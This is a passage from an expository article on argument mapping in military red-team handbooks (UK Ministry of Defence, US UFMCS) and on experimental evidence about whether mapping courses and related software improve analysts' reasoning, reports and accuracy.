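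Assumption Sensitivity Analysis, another tool in version 9, deals with claims that must all be true for a plan to work, like co-premises in an argument map. Each participant anonymously writes down how likely each assumption is to hold, and the group averages the answers. In the handbook's example, the averages for six assumptions are 75%, 80%, 82%, 88%, 90% and 93%. Multiplying them gives about 36%.

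The handbook first describes this 36% as the probability that at least one assumption is invalid, and a few lines later as the likelihood that all of them are correct. Only the second can be right, and only if the assumptions are independent. The chance that at least one fails is then about 64%, so a planner who trusted the first description would underestimate that risk by almost half. The calculation also doesn't show whether the plan could still work if a particular assumption were false. On the convoy map, for example, the claim that the two roads are similar could be false without affecting the argument from the fall in attacks.

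### The British guide and its replacement

By contrast, the British Ministry of Defence's current handbook teaches argument mapping by name. The second edition of the ministry's *Red Teaming Guide* (January 2013) was about using independent red teams to help decision-makers. NATO based its own method, called alternative analysis, largely on that edition.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), the third edition, replaced the 2013 guide. It explains that formal red teams take time to set up, use scarce staff and may be too slow for fast-moving events. It therefore promotes a "red team mindset", meaning quick techniques that people apply to everyday problems without a separate team. In *New Red Teaming Handbook published* (2021), the ministry recommended the first part to anyone who has to solve problems and make decisions. The preface describes this change of approach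 but does not mention argument mapping, so it does not show whether the earlier guide already included the technique.

Mapping is not one of the everyday techniques. The Ministry of Defence puts it in the part of the handbook on formal red teams, as a way to check the logic of a plan. The thirteen steps come down to this:

- Find the plan's main conclusions and the argument for each.
- Write every component on its own slip of paper or sticky note and label it. An *assumption* is a point the author accepts without necessarily having proof, an *assertion* is a statement based on fact, a *deduction* is an inference from these, and a *conclusion* follows from the deductions.
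- Work backwards from the main conclusion, arranging the slips into a flow diagram. Set aside any "orphans" that connect to nothing.
- Mark unfounded assumptions, misread evidence and unsupported deductions in red.
- Follow the effect of each flaw from left to right, and list the information needed to repair it.

The last step is a good one, and Lengbeyer did much the same when he traced what happened to the tubes argument once the alloy claim failed. But the British diagram doesn't distinguish co-premises from separate reasons. On the convoy plan, arrows would run from both the fall in attacks and the northern road to "the valley road is secure". An analyst who marked one of them red couldn't tell from the instructions whether the deduction still stood.

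The diagram also has no boxes for objections or rebuttals. The analyst would mark "the patrols caused the fall" in red, but the procedure doesn't require writing the objection about the harvest next to it. A commander could see that the red team objected to the claim but not why, and the planners would have no place on the diagram to reply. The handbook tells red teams to make their findings fair and justifiable, which is easier when the reason for each red mark is written on the page.

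The Ministry of Defence has a separate technique for finding unstated assumptions, the assumptions check, which is one of the everyday habits. The reader looks for phrases such as "typically", "generally" and "experience has shown", and asks how valid each assumption is and what would happen if it were wrong. The convoy plan contains none of these phrases, so someone who relied on them would miss its most important assumption. In a longer version for formal red teams, the assumptions review, the team also asks whether an assumption is time-sensitive. That question could lead a planner to the harvest, but only if somebody had first noticed the assumption about the patrols.

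### Time, skill and worked examples

The Ministry of Defence says that its formal techniques can take several hours, but it gives no specific time for argument mapping. It says that individuals can use the techniques, but that a separate red team uses them best. It recommends a team of four to eight members, ideally six, with a mix of subject experts and good analytical thinkers who do not know the subject. Members should have critical-thinking skills and pay close attention to detail, but the handbook doesn't require previous training in logic or mapping.

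A beginner would therefore depend heavily on the instructions, which include only one sample diagram. Its boxes contain labels such as "Assumption 1" and "Deduction 2" instead of actual claims, so the reader never sees a sentence classified as an assertion or an assumption.

The annexes give full examples of three other techniques. The first uses the cone of plausibility, which builds several scenarios from one list of driving forces, to assess how stable an invented country, Fantasia, will be in a year. The second uses ACH to compare three groups that might have bombed Fantasia's capital. The third uses force field analysis to list the pressures for and against an adversary's likely attitude towards signing a peace agreement. Version 9 of the American manual also includes a worked ACH table, about a checkpoint bombing, but gives no example of argument deconstruction.

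### What is current, and what evidence the handbooks offer

The third edition is still the current British handbook in 2026. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* page (2010) showed no later edition in April, and the UK Resilience Academy's *Red Teaming Handbook* notice recommends the same book to civilian readers. It is less clear whether the American school, UFMCS, still teaches. Version 9 of its handbook explains how to enrol in resident courses, but its example year is 2018.

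Neither country's handbook gives a measured result for its training. In version 7, UFMCS states that its approach "has proven effective" in organisations from brigades to the Joint Staff, but cites no evaluation. According to version 6, the school revised the manual nearly every year, keeping what users said was useful and dropping what wasn't. User reports are a reasonable way to find out which exercises busy staff will use, but they can't show whether the training improved plans, because they include no comparison with how the same staff would have done without it.

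In its handbook, the Ministry of Defence cites well-known psychology experiments to show that people defer to authority, conform to a group and overlook what they do not expect. It cites no experiment to show that argument mapping reduces these problems.

The British handbook cites the Chilcot Inquiry, Britain's investigation of the Iraq war, which found that officials had presented the intelligence on Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty. The ministry sees "a strong argument" that red teaming could have produced a more robust analysis. The case of Iraq's aluminum tubes gives that argument some support, since an outsider might have asked who else built rockets from the same alloy. But a red team would have needed access to other agencies' files to find the answer.

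## Experiments on whether mapping improves analysts' reasoning

The red-team handbooks contain no measured results, so the evidence on argument mapping comes mainly from university teachers and from research that American agencies funded. These researchers measured different outcomes. Some tested whether a mapping course improves people's general reasoning, usually with multiple-choice questions and without mapping software. Others rated the reasoning in a particular report or analysis. A few checked whether analysts' judgments were accurate.

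A technique could improve analysts' reasoning skills, the quality of their reports or the accuracy of their conclusions without improving the other two. In 2002, an analyst with excellent reasoning skills could have written a careful report on Iraq's aluminum tubes and still reached the wrong conclusion because they didn't have another agency's files.

### Reasoning skill after a mapping course

Most of the evidence is about university students. Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, pooled 26 studies of one-semester courses in Australia, Europe and the United States. Students took a critical-thinking test at the start and end of each course. The average gain, with larger studies given more weight, was about 0.7 standard deviations (Cohen's d). It was 0.85 in the fifteen courses that made mapping the main activity, set plenty of homework and had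 instructors who were good at mapping.

Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in their chapter of Blair's book, give the gain from intensive courses as about 0.8 standard deviations. Ter Berg and van der Brugge (2013) write in *Teaching Critical Thinking with Rationale* that a gain of that size would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 79th percentile.

Some of this improvement would have happened anyway. Van Gelder cites other reviews, which found that an ordinary semester at university adds about 0.11 and that critical-thinking courses of all kinds add about 0.34. Subtracting these gains puts intensive mapping courses about 0.7 ahead of ordinary university study and about 0.5 ahead of other critical-thinking courses. These figures are rough because the students, teachers and tests all differed. A large randomised trial would give a fairer comparison, but van Gelder wrote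 in 2015 that nobody had run one.

Van Gelder had also developed the course and its software, and for some years was its only teacher, so his enthusiasm might explain some of the gain. Twardy's *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* describes a test of this possibility. Philosophers at nearby Monash University had doubted the method until Melbourne's students improved far more than theirs did. Twardy, a fairly inexperienced teacher from outside Melbourne, then took over the lectures. The class of about 135 gained 0.72 on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test (CCTST), about 90% of what van Gelder's classes had gained. This is good evidence that the course can work with a different lecturer, but van Gelder still taught two of the nine discussion groups, and Twardy acknowledges that there was no control group.

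### The course for intelligence analysts

Thomason's IARPA-funded project set a more ambitious target and used a different test. Before the results were in, ter Berg and van der Brugge explained that the project aimed for a gain of at least one standard deviation. The people taking the course included working analysts from Canadian intelligence and RAF Molesworth, a military base in England, as well as trainee analysts at James Madison University, midshipmen at the US Naval Academy, and undergraduates with no connection to intelligence.

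The designers added two teaching methods to the usual mapping practice. Students had to pass each module before starting the next, and could retake its online quizzes as often as they liked. They also explained their maps to one another in class and marked one another's work. The designers measured the results with logical-reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), and at some institutions they also used the CCTST.

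Van der Brugge (2018), in *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, calls the results "mixed". Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), citing the project's final report to IARPA, write in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* that gains on the CCTST matched those of earlier courses, but gains on the LSAT questions were only a third as large. If the CCTST gain was about 0.8, the LSAT gain would have been about 0.27, far short of the target. Cullen and colleagues do not give separate figures for the analysts, who might have done better or worse than the undergraduates.

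The LSAT result deserves more weight than the CCTST result. Cullen and colleagues point out that the two versions of the CCTST are not equally difficult and that some of their questions are identical or nearly so. A student who takes one version in February and the other in June may therefore score higher partly because they remember questions. The LSAT versions are more consistent, and scores on them correlate well with later academic results. Van der Brugge is wary even of the reliable tests, because it is unclear how far they measure anything beyond intelligence or careful reading.

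### Practice, teaching and self-selection

Cullen and colleagues then found a much larger gain on the LSAT questions among Princeton freshmen. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 students took a twelve-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from professional philosophy papers. They answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end than at the start, while 56 students who had not taken the seminar improved by about 0.5. The effect size was 0.71.

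A grader who did not know who wrote each essay also gave the seminar students higher marks, with an effect size of 0.87. That comparison is weaker because it used only fifteen seminar essays, and the other essays came from a large lecture course.

University rules did not allow the researchers to assign students to the seminar at random. Students applied for places, and keen students might have improved more with any teaching. To reduce this bias, the researchers recruited control students mainly from those who had wanted a place but not got one. The control students still started with a slightly higher average, 17.4 correct answers against 15.9, which left the seminar students more room to improve. When the researchers adjusted for starting scores, the seminar's advantage fell from about 2.1 questions to 1.5. Self-selection is therefore unlikely to account for the whole gain.

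Teaching is harder to rule out as an explanation for the improvement. The seminar students practised for at least ten hours a week, had three instructors for a class of fifteen, and received written comments on their maps every week. The control students had no training in argument analysis. Cullen and colleagues accept that their study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the maps. An agency that bought the software without hiring instructors would have little reason to expect the same result.

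Van Gelder (2006), in *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains*, complained that outsiders who tested the Melbourne method kept leaving out a crucial ingredient and then failed to get the same gains. He wrote that the most important ingredient was "lots of practice". This is a fair defence of the method as a whole, but it weakens the case that the diagrams themselves improve reasoning. The higher gains in the intensive courses do not settle whether the diagrams help, because those courses had more homework and better instructors as well as more mapping.

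Van der Brugge concludes that maps probably succeed because they help teachers teach. In Twardy's class, for example, all the students knew the Rabbit Rule for finding unstated premises, but for the first half of the semester they usually broke it in their own maps. The teacher only had to write "RR" on a map for the student to quickly work out which premise was missing. With an essay, the teacher would first have had to work out what the argument was. An analyst who maps alone doesn't get this feedback.

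Software might eventually do some of this work. Butchart, Forster and colleagues (2009) found a gain of 0.45 when a program checked students' maps as they built them (*Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback*). That gain is well below the average for intensive courses, but the method needs far less of an instructor's time. Software from IARPA's REASON programme would comment on prose instead of maps. HSToday describes the programme's goal as software that automatically points out additional evidence and weak reasoning in an analyst's draft report.

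### The untested rival

Even if the gains came from laying out every premise, an analyst could do that without drawing anything. Lengbeyer concedes that the value of mapping depends on how it compares with rival methods. The simplest rival is a numbered list of premises. Part of the tubes argument would look like this:

1. The tubes suit centrifuges.
2. The tubes do not suit conventional rockets.
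3. Iraq has no other use for the tubes.
4. Iraq will put the tubes to a use they suit.
5. Iraq will therefore use the tubes for centrifuges. (From 1, 2, 3 and 4 together.)

Like the lines on a map, the note in brackets shows that the four claims are co-premises. To show a separate reason, the analyst would add another note, such as "also from 6 alone". The list fits in an email and needs no special software. A map may be easier to follow once there are thirty claims, since a reader of the list has to keep looking back to see what "from 14 and 22" refers to.

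None of the mapping courses compared diagrams with prose. In 2018 Cullen and colleagues said they had begun laboratory experiments on a similar question. One group would learn from diagrams and the other from prose. Both would then answer questions about the structure of short arguments while looking at either a diagram or a matching verbal description. If the groups did equally well, the diagrams would have had no advantage over prose.

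### Diagramming a single article

The courses lasted months, whereas *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* (Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues, 2004) tested what people can do after a short tutorial. The researchers worked at MITRE, a research company that evaluates tools for intelligence agencies. Twenty-two employees from its intelligence-analysis interest group took part. Of the twenty who described their backgrounds, ten had worked in intelligence analysis.

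The researchers used Toulmin's scheme, in which the evidence for a claim is called its grounds. Twelve people read an article arguing that better health care in the United States could also be cheaper, and ten read one arguing that the Saudi monarchy would not survive the next ten years. The researchers had edited both articles to seem reasonable but have serious gaps. Participants first rated the argument's soundness on a five-point scale. They then spent about 24 minutes on the tutorial and 44 minutes on the third step, which was mostly diagramming, before rating the argument again.

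If diagrams expose weak reasoning, both sets of ratings should have become more critical. Ratings of the health-care article became more critical by 0.6 of a point, but ratings of the Saudi article became less critical by 0.2 of a point, which could easily be chance. Even the health-care result is weak evidence, because it is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks only for a change in the predicted direction. There was also no control group, so the participants might have become more critical simply because they reread the article closely.

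The diagrams varied widely. For the Saudi article, one person listed a single item as grounds and another listed 22. Nine of the ten included at least one rebuttal (Toulmin's word for a condition that undermines the argument), even though the researchers had left rebuttals out of the article. Perhaps these readers thought of their own objections, as a good analyst should. But a colleague who saw only the diagram would wrongly assume that the article's author had considered them.

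In the next stage, participants judged the other article from somebody else's diagram before reading it. Those who started with a diagram of the health-care article rated the argument 1.2 points less sound than they did after reading the article itself. Cheikes and colleagues think it more likely that people had trouble understanding the diagrams than that the diagrams helped them see weaknesses that were hard to see in the prose. Their reason is that the diagrams people found hardest to follow tended to get the worst ratings.

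Toulmin's scheme does not group co-premises as an argument map does, and a 24-minute tutorial provides far less practice than a semester of training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a well-trained analyst could do with a map. It is better evidence that diagramming software and a short tutorial are not enough to improve analysts' reports. Cheikes and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, though they doubted that analysts would accept longer training.

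### IARPA's later experiments on analysts' reports

IARPA later ran a larger programme, CREATE, which paid four academic teams to develop software that would help groups of analysts write better-reasoned reports. The Melbourne team, which again included van Gelder and Barnett, built a platform called SWARM. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues, 2020) compared reports that groups of professional analysts wrote on the platform with reports that those analysts produced using their organisations' normal methods. The platform's reports were better reasoned, with an effect size of 1.37. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average report from the platform would have scored higher than about 91% of the others.

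This is the largest effect in the literature on analysts' reasoning reviewed so far. It is also the best result that one of the best-known advocates of argument mapping has had with professional analysts, but he got it with a different technique, Contending Analyses. Group members put forward rival analyses of a problem, and the team picks the most promising to develop. The aim is to stop people from agreeing before they have thought about the question independently. The analysts also had new software and were working in groups, so the result does not show how much the technique contributed by itself.

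Such experiments rely on people to score the reasoning, and raters may disagree about what good reasoning is. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had fifteen people score 64 reports to see how reliably they could judge quality. They concluded that applying the American tradecraft standards reliably takes more than one rater.

Another CREATE team tested whether a technique should have a fixed order. Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning*, recruited Americans with at least a bachelor's degree through an online marketplace for small tasks. Some reasoned without help, some followed a technique with steps in a set order, and some used TRACE, which let them move between activities as they liked. Those who used TRACE reasoned best.

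The result is a reason to be cautious about teaching Pherson and Heuer's eight steps for mapping as a strict sequence, although the study tested a different fixed technique on people who were not analysts. An analyst who thinks of a strong objection while writing down the first reason should add it immediately rather than wait for step 5.

### Accuracy, and Heuer's objection to measuring it

The mapping courses and the MITRE experiment did not test whether people reached more accurate conclusions. Researchers have tested this for ACH, and in an experiment published in 2018, analysts who used it judged probabilities slightly less accurately than a control group.

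ACH's poor result may come from the way it adds up evidence. Suppose an analyst rates five items from −2 (highly inconsistent with a hypothesis) to 2 (highly consistent). Hypothesis A gets 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while hypothesis B gets 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH counts only the negative ratings, so A scores −2, B scores −1, and B ranks higher even though four of the five items strongly fit A. An argument map would keep those four items as reasons for A, so the poor result for ACH does not show that mapping would do equally badly.

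Heuer, who devised ACH, wanted researchers to assess the quality of analysis rather than its accuracy. In *The Evolution of Structured Analytic Techniques* (2009), he argued to a National Research Council committee that an analyst can judge only from what is known at the time, and that circumstances may change afterwards. It is also hard to tell whether a probability was right. If an analyst gives a coup a 70% chance and it does not happen, the estimate may still have been good.

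A single outcome cannot show whether a 70% prediction was well calibrated, but about seventy of a hundred such predictions should come true. If only forty do, the analyst is overconfident. Experimenters can also set problems for which they know the correct probability. Another of the CREATE teams ran a similar test of software for building Bayesian networks, and found that the software improved individuals' probabilistic reasoning by about 0.8 standard deviations. Ratings of quality cannot replace such tests, because a clear, well-organised report may rest on a false premise that none of the raters recognises.

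Artner, Girven and Bruce examined 63 intelligence reports from 2013 and 2014 for the RAND Corporation study *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. They found that the agencies did not systematically evaluate their techniques, and suggested checking whether reports that used a technique received better quality scores from ODNI. This check would take few resources, but a correlation would not show that the technique helped, because careful analysts may be more likely both to use a technique and to write a good report.

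Artner and colleagues also recommended controlled experiments under realistic conditions. Dhami et al. (2019) randomly assigned fifty analysts to use ACH or not and gave them a problem with known probabilities. A trial of mapping could use the same design and add a third group that writes numbered lists.
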